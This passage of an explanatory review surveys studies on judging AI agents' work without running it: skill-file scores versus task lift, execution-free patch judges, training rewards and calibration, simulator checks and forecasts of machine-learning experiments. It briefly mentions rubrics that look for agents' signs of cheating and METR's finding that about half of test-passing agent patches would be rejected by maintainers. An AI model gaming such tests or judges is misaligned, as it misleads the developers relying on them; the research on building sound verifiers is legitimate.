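If each file had only two numbers instead of thousands, a strong file might be at (3, 1) and its weak partner at (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). A new file at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 before standardising, because only the first number counts.

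The method gave identical results when it scored the same file five times, and changing blank lines or list markers reversed at most 5% of the rankings between files. On 518 files it had not trained on, half of them weak, it scored a randomly chosen strong file above a randomly chosen weak one 87% of the time, averaged over the six properties. Choosing by length alone identified the strong file 54% of the time in this test but 80% of the time within matched pairs, so the weak versions often differed in length as well as in the property they were meant to lack.

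Han and colleagues compared the scores with lift by running Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench tasks, three times with a file and three times without. The benchmark's automatic checks determined whether each run passed, which is a firmer outcome than the NVIDIA team's model-graded one. Han and colleagues left out the first property because it concerns when to use a file. The scores for each of the other five had a Pearson correlation of about 0.78 with lift, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.716.

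The paper doesn't state how many files or tasks these correlations are based on, though there can be at most 87 tasks, the number in SkillsBench. The plots mix strong and weak files, with the weak ones mostly at the low end of lift, and the paper gives no separate correlation for the strong files. Some of the weak files are broken, not just worse than their partners. For example, to make a file inconsistent, Han and colleagues kept its description and replaced its instructions with those of another file. Any method that detects the mismatch will predict low lift, which is little evidence that it can rank two sensible files.

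The published averages allow a rough check on how much the weak files contribute to the correlation with lift. Among the 518 test files, the strong and weak groups differed by 0.75 standard deviations on workflow and by 1.36 on consistency, with the other three properties in between. With two groups of equal size, the correlation between a score and group membership is half that gap, so between 0.38 and 0.68. If the scores predicted only a file's group, their correlation with lift could not exceed those values. Since the correlation was 0.78, either the scores also predict lift within the groups, or the files used to calculate it were further apart in score than the test files.

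The second explanation seems at least as likely. Five scores for different properties all gave correlations within 0.008 of each other, even though some separate strong files from weak ones much better than others. That would make sense if all five reflected the same large contrast between good and bad files. The paper doesn't explain the similarity, and the published figures aren't enough to show whether the weak files account for most of the correlation.

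### Does a narrower range explain the conflict?

A judge might easily tell a finished help page from a half-empty one but be unable to rank five finished pages. Statisticians call this range restriction. When a sample covers only part of the range of scores, the correlation within that sample is lower, even if the underlying relationship is the same.

People wrote the NVIDIA files for real use, and most of the files passed the judge. Other evidence also suggests that public files are similar in quality. *SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rated 4,098 public files on nine aspects of quality. The overall scores averaged 0.80 out of 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.046, and none fell below 0.5.

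A standard formula gives the correlation to expect in the narrower sample:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the wide sample, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow sample divided by that in the wide one. With r = 0.78 and u = 0.3, so that the real files are less than a third as spread out, the top of the fraction is 0.234 and the bottom is 0.668. The result is about 0.35. Other values of u give:

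| Spread of the real files compared with the wide sample (u) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 |

For the formula to predict a correlation as low as 0.22, the top of the NVIDIA interval, u would have to be below about 0.19, which is hard to believe. Removing the whole weak group from Han and colleagues' test data would leave roughly 73% to 93% of the spread, depending on the property, and the formula would then predict a correlation of 0.67 or more. Simple range restriction can therefore explain only part of the gap between the two studies.

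However, the formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to lift over the whole range, which may not be true of skill files. Lift could fall sharply when the instructions belong to the wrong file or leave out a vital command, but hardly change between a decent file and an excellent one. The correlation would then be high in a sample with many broken files and close to zero among sound ones, however widely their scores varied. This would fit both studies, but testing it requires computing the correlation among the strong files alone.

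The studies also differ in ways unrelated to range. Han and colleagues used one agent and one set of automatic checks. The NVIDIA team mixed four harnesses, relied on model graders and used a composite that mostly measures how the agent went about its work. The studies also used different kinds of score. A score trained on thousands of internal numbers may capture things that a prompted judge leaves out of its verdict. Nobody has yet tested both kinds on the same files with the same outcomes.

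### Rival versions of a file

The NVIDIA correlation is across files for different jobs. A developer more often has to choose between two versions of a file for the same job. That choice may be easier for a judge, because the tasks and the agent's unaided ability are the same for both versions.

*SkillAdam* (2026) describes a method that improves a skill file by repeatedly testing it on tasks and revising it, and compares the results with those of an older method, SkillOpt. GPT-5.5 scored the final files from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as relevance and handling of constraints, without being told which method had produced each file. Files from the new method averaged 3.88 and those from SkillOpt averaged 3.30. The new method's file scored higher in all ten test areas.

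The judge picked the better-performing file wherever the two methods' task results differed. Of the eight results reported for both methods, the new method was ahead on seven and tied on one. Its lead ranged from 0.2 percentage points on a question-answering test to 10 points on travel planning, with one run per test case.

This is encouraging, but it is closer to one observation than to ten, because every comparison is between the same two methods. If one method usually produces more detailed files and the judge gives detail higher scores, the judge will favor that method every time, even if detail isn't what makes the files work. The paper doesn't report whether a bigger gap in judge scores went with a bigger gap in results. A verdict that is right for one agent could also be wrong for another. When the smaller GPT-5.4-mini used the same files, SkillOpt's version did better on the question-answering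 test, by 80.8% to 78.9%.

Another way to test a score is to use it to guide revision and see whether the results improve. Han and colleagues had a language model revise skill files for a group of SkillsBench tasks. The average result was 18.6% with the original files, 38.3% with files revised without any scores, and 48.1% with files revised using information about which properties had scored badly. Revision alone therefore accounted for two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 9.8 points suggest that the scores helped the model find real weaknesses, though the paper reports neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error.

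Sun and colleagues revised instruction files to raise a quality score they had devised, and average task success rose from 89.6% to 96.0%. They had no comparison group of files revised without the score, so some of this gain, perhaps most of it, could come from revision itself. They also give a quick way to estimate a new file's score without running it. They measure some aspects directly from the text and, for the other six, average the ratings of the eight most similar files. Those six estimates correlated with the full ratings at between 0.25 and 0.67. These correlations are not evidence that the quick method predicts lift, because the full ratings cover things like whether different models plan the same steps and do not include task success.

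Revision can also do harm. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, took the human-written files for 40 SkillsBench tasks and made shorter versions. In one version, a program kept some of the original sentences and dropped the rest. For two others, GPT-5.5 broke the file down into short instructions, and a script then wrote these out either as running text or under headings with labelled fields. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, attempted each task three times with each version:

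| File given to the agent | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 15.8–38.3% |
| Rewrite with headings and fields | 29.2% | 17.5–41.7% |
| Rewrite as running text | 37.5% | 25.0–50.0% |
| Original | 42.5% | 30.8–54.2% |
| Original with sentences removed | 44.2% | 32.5–56.7% |

On these figures, the structured rewrite reduced the original's lift from 15.8 points to 2.5. The intervals all overlap, but they are wide mainly because some tasks are much harder than others. Comparing the two versions task by task removes that variation and shows the structured rewrite to be 13.3 points worse, with an interval from 4.2 to 22.5. After Xu and Wu correct for making eight such comparisons, the p-value is 0.08, so the loss is probable but not firmly established.

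They suggest that the rewriting dropped details whose usefulness becomes clear only during the task. This would also explain why revision helped in the other two studies. Han and colleagues started with files that gave poor results, and Sun and colleagues' revisions mostly filled in missing steps, which made the agent's input slightly longer. Xu and Wu, by contrast, started with good files and cut them by a third or more.

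No judge scored the versions in this experiment, so the results can't show that a judge would have chosen wrongly. They do show that a judge would have to detect a missing detail, which might be a single parameter. The structured rewrite has short instructions in order under clear headings, which meets much of the NVIDIA rubric, and a judge that reads only the rewrite can't detect the omission.

### One file on several tasks

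Even a judge that understood a file perfectly couldn't give it a single score that was right for every task. Han and colleagues looked at human-written files that SkillsBench uses, unchanged, in more than one task. A spreadsheet file barely changed the success rate on some tasks and raised it much more on others, with a gap of 66.7 percentage points between its smallest and largest effects. For a file on a formal planning language, the gap was only 7.4 points. Each condition had three runs, so a single run can change a success rate by 33 points, and chance probably accounts for some of the 66.7-point gap.

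The gap is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's main result, a correlation of 0.78, which means the scores account for about 61% of the variation in lift. The spreadsheet file has only one set of scores, so they can't account for differences between its tasks. Both findings can be true if most of the variation in the main analysis came from the contrast between strong and weak files, which is another reason to suspect that it did.

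A judge can avoid this limit if its prompt includes the task as well as the file. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate, from 1 to 5, how well the files that an agent had found covered the task. When the files written for the tasks were left out of the pool, the average rating of Claude's selections fell from 4.01 to 3.49, and Claude's success rate fell from 40.1% to 38.4%.

Liu and colleagues used the ratings to explain when it helps to let an agent adapt the files before starting work. For Claude, adapting them added 8 points with the better-rated files and nothing with the others. Kimi K2.5 showed the opposite pattern. It lost 7 points with its better-rated files (rated 3.83) and gained 3 with its worse-rated ones (3.31). These are averages over whole conditions, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether the rating for a single task predicted success on that task.

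## Programs judged without being run

Unlike a skill file, a program contains most of what a judge needs to predict its performance, if the judge examines the right parts. Its performance is also easier to measure than lift, because developers can run tests.

Most programming changes existing software. A patch lists the lines to remove from a project's code and the lines to add. Tests are small programs that call the project's code and compare the results with the correct ones. Some tests fail before a bug fix and should pass after it. Others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. In most of the studies below, a patch counts as good if it passes both kinds.

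### Why anyone would avoid running the tests

Execution-free judging means deciding whether a program works without running it. It is useful partly because tests are often missing. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that only 28% of the fixes in popular Python projects that met their quality criteria came with tests.

Another reason to judge patches without running them is the work that testing takes. Before the tests can run, someone has to install the project with the right versions of all the libraries it uses. Xu and colleagues estimate that this takes a person about seven minutes per issue, even with help from a language model. Training a coding agent requires far more testing, because the agent learns from its successes and failures over a huge number of attempts. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026)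 puts the number of patches to check in one training run at around 100,000. Test environments also tend to crash when hundreds of them run at once. The judge that Xu and colleagues trained needed about a second per patch.

### A local function named format

Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a bug in how it displayed the two-digit form of years before 1000. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) use two patches for this bug to show how a careful reader can go wrong. In slightly simplified form, patch 1 calculates the two digits as `format(year, "04d")[-2:]`, while patch 2 uses `'%02d' % (year % 100)`.

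For the year 476, Patch 1 seems to pad the year to four digits, "0476", and keep the last two, "76". Patch 2 divides the year by 100 and keeps the remainder, which is also 76. A judge that reasoned freely concluded that the patches give identical results.

Patch 1 crashes because it calls the wrong `format` function. Python has a built-in `format` that pads numbers, but this file defines another function with the same name, and Python uses a file's own definitions before its built-in ones. The file's `format` takes a date and a pattern. Patch 1 passes it the number 476 and the pattern "04d", so the function tries to look up the day of a number, and the program stops with an error.

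The patch doesn't show that the file has its own definition of the built-in function. The judge has to open the file to find that definition, at line 340, and has little reason to look because the built-in is so familiar.

### Making the judge show its evidence

Ugare and Chandra's remedy is a template that the judge must fill in before it answers. They call the result a certificate. For a pair of patches, the judge has to:

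1. state what each patch changes and what the tests check
2. trace the code for each relevant test and say whether the test passes with each patch
3. name a test on which the patches differ, or explain why there is none
4. conclude whether the patches would get the same test results

With the template, the judge looked up `format`, found Django's version and correctly predicted the crash.

The main judge in Ugare and Chandra's experiments was Claude Opus 4.5. It could search and read the whole project and try out small pieces of ordinary Python, but it could not run the project or its tests. They first gave it 170 difficult pairs of patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. In some pairs, the patches looked alike but only one passed the tests, and in the others, both passed. The judge was right on 78.2% of pairs when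 it reasoned freely and on 88.8% when it used the template, which took 2.8 times as many steps.

Most of the improvement came from pairs where both patches worked. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 78.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy on pairs where one patch failed rose from 78.6% to 82.9%. These percentages fit a set of 100 pairs of the first kind and 70 of the second, so the template corrected a net 15 false alarms but only 3 missed failures. It mainly stopped the judge from seeing differences that didn't matter, so the Django example is not typical of what it fixed.

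The second experiment was closer to practical use. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches from one coding agent, half of them good, and asked whether each would get the same test results as the reference patch written by the project's developers.

| How the judge worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files too | 82.0% | 87.5% |
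| Exploring the project and reasoning freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the project and filling in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple program that measures how similar two texts are reached 73%, and even that flatters it, because Ugare and Chandra chose its pass mark on the same 200 patches. For Opus, access to the whole project made almost no difference until the template told it what to look for. (With 200 patches, each figure has a margin of error of about four points.)

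Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the remaining errors. Sometimes the judge still assumed what a function did without tracing it. Sometimes the function came from an outside library whose source wasn't available, and the judge guessed what it did from its name. And sometimes the judge identified a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that it wouldn't affect any test.

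The judge in this experiment had the advantage of reading both the reference patch and the tests. A developer who has both already has a solution to the issue, so this kind of judge saves the work of running tests but doesn't help when there are too few of them.

### Judging with neither tests nor a reference

Xu and colleagues gave judges only the issue description and the patches. They used 1,340 patches from four coding agents, about half of them good, and showed the judge four patches for the same issue at a time. Accuracy ranged from 61.2% for GPT-4o to 76.2% for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.8%. These judges also could not explore the project, so the missing tests explain only part of the gap from 93%.

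Judges did better when they saw four patches together than when they saw one alone, which they tended to accept whether it was good or bad. Comparing patches can reveal a fault that is otherwise easy to miss, such as failing to handle a missing value. Accuracy was highest, close to 90%, when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different.

A judge can make up for some of the missing information by studying the project first. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues' *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the code and writes a rubric for the issue before seeing any patch. The rubric covers the scope of the changes, the requirements in the issue, signs of cheating and how the program should behave when it runs. GPT-5 then marks each patch against the rubric.

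Raghavendra and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-32B, write 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and then compared ways of choosing one:

| How the patch was chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% |
| By running tests that Sonnet 4.5 had written | 33.6% |
| By GPT-5's score for the patch alone | 37.1% |
| By GPT-5's marks on the rubric | 40.6% |
| Perfectly, using the real tests | 51.4% |

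The rubric gained 18 of a possible 29 points. It also did better than running the code, because model-written tests can be faulty or fail to separate good patches from bad ones.

### Judges that accept almost everything

He and colleagues gave the judge the project, the patch and the text of the tests, but no reference patch. Their first set, from the SWE-bench-Live benchmark, has 64 good patches and 64 bad ones. They used projects newer than the models to reduce the chance that a judge had seen the answer in training.

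They score judges mainly on how well they reject bad patches, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of rejections that are correct, with recall, the share of bad patches that the judge rejects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.256 with an accuracy of 54.7% when it worked as a plain agent with no special rules. These figures imply that it rejected 10 of the 64 bad patches and 4 of the 64 good ones. Most of its rejections were correct (a precision of 10/14, or 0.71), but it caught few of the bad patches (a recall of 10/64, or 0.16).

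He and colleagues' system, also called Agentic Interpretation, turns the idea of a template into rules that the judge can't ignore. The judge submits its evidence one record at a time to the harness, which is ordinary software and enforces several rules:

- Every analysis of a test must cite a file and line that exist.
- The judge cannot accept a patch after recording that a test would fail.
- It cannot give any verdict while a required analysis is missing.
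- Before accepting a patch, it must argue the opposite case, recheck the test it is least sure about and account for any tests it did not trace.

The harness also keeps the accepted records visible to the judge and lists what is still missing. But it can't check whether a cited line supports the judge's claim about it.

The table shows the F1 scores and the numbers of correct verdicts implied by those scores and the published accuracies. The results with enforced rules are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

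| Judge | Rules | F1 | Bad patches rejected (of 64) | Good patches accepted (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 0.598 | 29 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Enforced | 0.654 | 35 | 55 |
| GLM-5 | None | 0.256 | 10 | 60 |
| GLM-5 | Enforced | 0.543 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 0.032 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Enforced | 0.496 | 36 | 19 |

GLM-5 was better at telling good patches from bad ones when it had the rules. Without them, it accepted 94% of good patches and 84% of bad ones, a gap of about 9 points. With them, the gap was about 26 points, though GLM-5 still accepted more than half of the bad patches.

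Qwen3-Next-80B improved so much for a different reason, which is that the rules mainly got it to give a verdict. As a plain agent, it usually ran out of turns without giving one, which He and colleagues count as wrong. It was therefore right on only 8 of 128 patches, far fewer than random guessing would get. Even with the rules, its accuracy was 42.7%, below chance. F1 scores can obscure this, because a judge that rejected every patch would score 0.667, higher than any judge in the table.

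For Opus 4.8, the gain is small enough that He and colleagues claim no effect. They also tested Opus 4.8 on 200 longer patches, mostly for new features, and its accuracy was 65.5% without the rules and 71.0% with them. GLM-5's accuracy on those patches was about 50% with or without the rules.

He and colleagues also tried Ugare and Chandra's template without enforcement, and it made little difference. On the first set, Opus 4.8 scored 68.8% with the template and 69.5% without it. Both scores are far below the 93% that the older Opus 4.5 reached in the earlier experiment. The most likely reason is that the earlier experiment provided a reference patch, and comparing a patch with a known solution is easier than working out all of a patch's consequences without one. But the patches and projects also differed, and neither study tested the same patches with and without a reference.

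### Choosing the best patch and scoring every patch

Developers mainly use judges of patches either to pick the highest-scoring of several patches written by an agent or to score every patch as a reward in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge that is good at picking patches can still give poor rewards for training.

Their judges are language models trained on agents' past attempts, labelled by whether the tests passed. The judge reads the record of an attempt and answers yes or no. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as a share of the probability it gives to either answer. (The judge runs nothing itself, but the record can include the results of code that the agent ran.)

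Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a judge, A and B. Using A to choose among an agent's attempts raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 points, and using B raised it by 4.5, so the two looked equally good. But when each judge supplied the reward for training an agent, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Judges A and B did differ on two other measures. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. They also differed in calibration, which is how closely a judge's scores match success rates. For example, about 90% of the patches that a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.9 will work. A's calibration error was a third of B's.

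An invented example shows how a judge can choose well and still fail on these measures. Suppose it gives these scores to patches for two bugs:

| | Good patch | Bad patch |
|---|---|---|
| Bug 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bug 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The judge scores the good patch above the bad one for both bugs. But the bad patch for bug 1 scores far above the good patch for bug 2, so the AUC is 0.75, and a pass mark of 0.5 would accept both patches for bug 1 and neither for bug 2. If these scores were used as a reward, they would depend mostly on which bug the agent was working on.

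A measure of ranking within each task, such as the share of issues solved by choosing the best of 16 patches, cannot show whether a judge's scores mean the same thing from one task to the next. Likewise, an AUC computed across all issues cannot show how well a judge ranks patches for the same issue. Raghavendra and colleagues report such an AUC of 0.886 for their rubrics, but some of that could come from easy issues having both higher scores and more good patches.

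The comparison of A and B involves only two judges, which differed in both AUC and calibration, so it can't show which mattered more. A later experiment supports the general point. Shum and colleagues trained agents with their final judge and with a poorly calibrated one that was about as good at choosing. On SWE-bench-Live, agents trained with the final judge solved 20.4% of issues, compared with 12.0% for those trained with the other. Combining the final judge's score with real tests worked best, at 22.4%, compared with 20.0% for the tests alone.

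### When most patches are bad

Half of Ugare and Chandra's 200 patches were good and half were bad, but coding agents rarely produce such an even split. In Raghavendra and colleagues' study, for example, Qwen3-32B's patches solved the issue 22.6% of the time.

Suppose a judge is right 93% of the time on good and bad patches alike, and a developer uses it on 1,000 patches of which 200 are good. It accepts 93% of the good ones, which is 186. It also accepts 7% of the 800 bad ones, which is 56. The developer ends up with 242 accepted patches, and only 77% of them work. In general, the share of accepted patches that are good is

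b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

where b is the base rate, s the share of good patches accepted (sensitivity) and c the share of bad ones rejected (specificity). The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Patches that are good before judging | Accepted patches that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 41% |

This judge is still very useful when only 20% of patches are good, because about three quarters of the patches it accepts are good. A judge that accepts patches too readily is much less useful. Without enforced rules, Opus 4.8 accepted 60 of He and colleagues' 64 good patches and 35 of the 64 bad ones. At the same rates, it would accept about 188 of the 200 good patches and 438 of the 800 bad ones, so only 30% of the accepted patches would work.

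### Programs that reproduce the past

Passing a test shows that a program works under the conditions of the test, but simulators are built to predict what would happen under conditions that nobody has tested. For example, a bank might have a language model write a program that simulates how loan applications move through its offices, then use it to predict what would happen with fewer staff or faster paperwork.

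People usually check a simulator by testing whether it reproduces past records. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan simulator that passed this check with a perfect score. The program ignored the recorded times for filling in a form and always used one day, which matched the records because every applicant in them had taken exactly one day. For a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, the program still used one day, so its answer was a full day late.

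Their alternative, Vouch, decides whether to trust each answer separately. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the question into a precise change, such as a new duration for one applicant's form. Vouch checks that the change makes sense for the process.
2. Vouch runs the simulator on the original records and requires an exact match.
3. It makes a small change of the same kind and checks that the output responds as the rules of the process require. For the loan simulator, it adds an hour to another applicant's form. That applicant's results must change, and nothing earlier may change.
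4. It stores any failure, so that it can decline later questions that depend on the same kind of change.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested this on 62 simulators written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, covering loans, pharmacies, manufacturing and computer operations. Without further checks, 277 of the simulators' answers (4.4%) were wrong. Checking against past records left 207 wrong answers. Vouch left 5, but it also declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers.

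Nearly all the improvement over the check against records came from one of the three systems used to build the simulators. Most of the wrong answers involved a change in how often cases take each route, which had never varied in the records. In one example, six simulators gave a loan case's finishing time as 47,253 seconds, exactly as recorded, when the correct answer was 207,014.

Haiku also served as a judge, in three different set-ups. To make the comparison fair, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues kept each judge's most confident answers, up to the number that Vouch had accepted:

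| What the Haiku judge did | Answers in the sample | Wrong answers it accepted | Wrong answers Vouch accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code, records, question and answer | 2,028 | 20 (1.1%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Read the code and records once, for all questions | 6,352 | 196 (3.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Could also run the program | 679 | 8 (1.4%) | 0 |

The judge that read the program without the question did little better than accepting everything. A fault in the program often matters only for certain questions, so one verdict on the whole program can't be right for all of them. The judge that could run the program did so for only 42% of answers and decided the rest by reading.

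Stronger judges may do as well as Vouch. Sonnet and three open-weight models tied with it, but the samples had only 32 to 101 answers, of which at most four were wrong. Sonnet accepted no wrong answers in either set-up, and when it judged by reading alone it trusted 94% of the answers, compared with 84% for Vouch. These results are promising, but there were too few wrong answers to tell which is safer.

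When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues changed the rules of a process by adding one worker, every simulator failed the check against records, so Vouch accepted none of the simulators' answers, 47% of which were wrong. A simpler method did better by accepting a simulator's answer only when Haiku reached the same answer from the rules and records. It accepted answers to 47% of the questions, and all of them were correct. Vouch also depends on tests that people wrote by hand for each kind of change, so it may miss faults that they did not anticipate.

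### What running the code adds

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, directly measured the difference between judging a program by reading it and by running it. They collected 32 short programs that simulate physical processes such as heat, waves and fluid flow, and made a faulty copy of each with a small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The faulty copies still ran but produced physically impossible results.

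A judge first read each program and decided whether its physics was valid. It could then take up to six actions, such as modifying and running the program or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict. Running the code raised the accuracy of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.3 points when its built-in reasoning was off. Gemini 3.7 Flash, set to reason at length, was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the code added only 1.9 points.

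Short textbook programs are easier to judge by reading because everything that matters fits on a page or two. In a large project, a judge may have to find one relevant definition among thousands of files.

Running code can also lead a judge to the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash often detected that a simulation had blown up but attributed the failure to the wrong line. Even with reasoning switched on, 31% of its explanations for correctly rejected programs missed every real fault, while Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one. Another model graded these explanations, and its grades mostly matched an expert's on a sample of 20. A wrong explanation doesn't matter if the judge only has to accept or reject the program, but it does if someone wants to use it to make repairs.

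Even the stronger model could run a program and get no useful information from it. In one case, a wave simulation wrongly included an extra force. The model ran a numerical check that didn't test for this force, found that the results matched the values it expected, and declared the program valid. Vouch has an advantage over a judge that can run code for a similar reason, because it always chooses a test aimed at the change in question.

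### When passing the tests is not enough

All of these comparisons on patches assume the test results are correct, but tests sometimes pass bad patches and reject good ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well.

Tests also pass patches that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review patches by AI agents. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR found that the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

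Maintainers don't always agree on human work either, so METR included human-written patches and adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected them. The estimate of one half includes this adjustment. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the main problem.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human developers, they also could not revise their patches after a review. METR therefore does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. But the result does mean that a judge can correctly predict that a patch will pass the tests and still be wrong about whether maintainers want it. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 242 patches, and 186 of them passed the tests. If maintainers merged half of those 186 and none of the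 others, they would merge only 38% of the patches the judge accepted.

A judge that disagrees with the tests may sometimes be right. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on their rubrics. In 54% of the rubric failures, the complaint identified a plausible problem, such as a fix that treated the symptom but not the cause. The other 46% were mostly false alarms, such as when the rubric required one particular fix. But GPT-5 sorted the complaints into these groups, and the researchers did not ask the projects' maintainers whether they agreed.

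## Machine-learning experiments predicted before they are run

A machine-learning program's score, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly, depends on its training data and on a training process that nobody can follow line by line. A judge that reads the program sees little of either, whereas the code and tests contain nearly everything that decides whether a patch passes. A good forecast would still be valuable, because training can take hours or weeks and AI agents propose changes much faster than anyone can try them.

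### From a proposed change to a new score

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ask models to predict a program's score after a proposed change. The prompt contains a description of the problem, the current code and its score, a description of the change, and the exact edits that implement it. This task is narrower than choosing between whole research proposals because each prediction concerns a single change to a program that already works.

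One of the starting programs classified text by its words and had a log loss of 0.432. (Log loss measures error, so lower is better.) Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions. This lowered the log loss to 0.361, the number a perfect judge would have predicted.

GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 produced the ideas while working on eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. For each competition, each model proposed and implemented four changes to a middling solution, then proposed two further changes to each of the four results. That makes 12 ideas per model per competition, or 288 in all. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 because a run failed or a model gave no usable forecast, leaving 269.

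Half of the ideas were supposed to make the score worse. These had to be changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, with no deliberate bugs. The models proposing them often got the direction wrong. When told to improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When told to worsen it, they accidentally improved it 15%, 15% and 27% of the time, respectively.

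A gain of 0.01 can be large in one competition and trivial in another. Bansal and colleagues therefore divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes in the same competition, and counted improvements as positive.

### How good the forecasts were

Five models forecast every idea, each at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
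| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation between forecast and actual changes, so making all of a model's forecasts too small by the same factor does not lower R². The slope is the average rise in the forecast when the actual change rises by 1σ.

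About 57% of the ideas failed to improve the score, so a judge that always answered "worse" would be right about direction about that often. A tougher baseline is to guess that each idea moved the score the way its proposer had been told to move it. By the published percentages, that guess would be right for roughly 74% of ideas. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which saw the idea but not the instruction behind it, did slightly worse than that. All five models did better when Bansal and colleagues left out changes smaller than 0.25σ, whose direction may be due to chance.

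Every slope is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When an idea gained 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast about 1.2σ. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would predict less extreme values, because extreme results are usually partly due to factors the judge couldn't know about. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't mean that a developer should scale the forecasts up.

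A developer can check whether the forecasts are too timid or too bold by averaging the actual gains of the ideas forecast to gain 1σ. The published figures allow an estimate of this average, because the slope of actual gains against forecast gains equals R² divided by the slope in the table. The estimate is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8σ, for Opus 5.5 and about 0.6σ for Kimi K3. Both are below 1σ, so by this test the forecasts were too bold and a developer should shrink them.

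Accuracy varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on spotting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a table of numerical data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each competition has only about 34 ideas, so one or two huge changes alone can produce a high R².

In one published example, the competition is to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed using a column that gives the buyer's username, if known. A name in that column shows that the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. Kimi K3 forecast a loss.

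To make the score worse in the dog-breed competition, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's internal weights small. Opus 5.5 forecast that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1σ. Whether a stronger penalty helps depends on how badly the model was overfitting (learning chance patterns in its training data), and the code doesn't show that.

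### Effort, context and authorship

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning made little difference for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

Extra context had a smaller effect. The three strongest models did worse when they saw the idea without the code edits, and a description of the data with its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but Opus 5.5 clearly did better when it saw everything than when it saw the idea alone.

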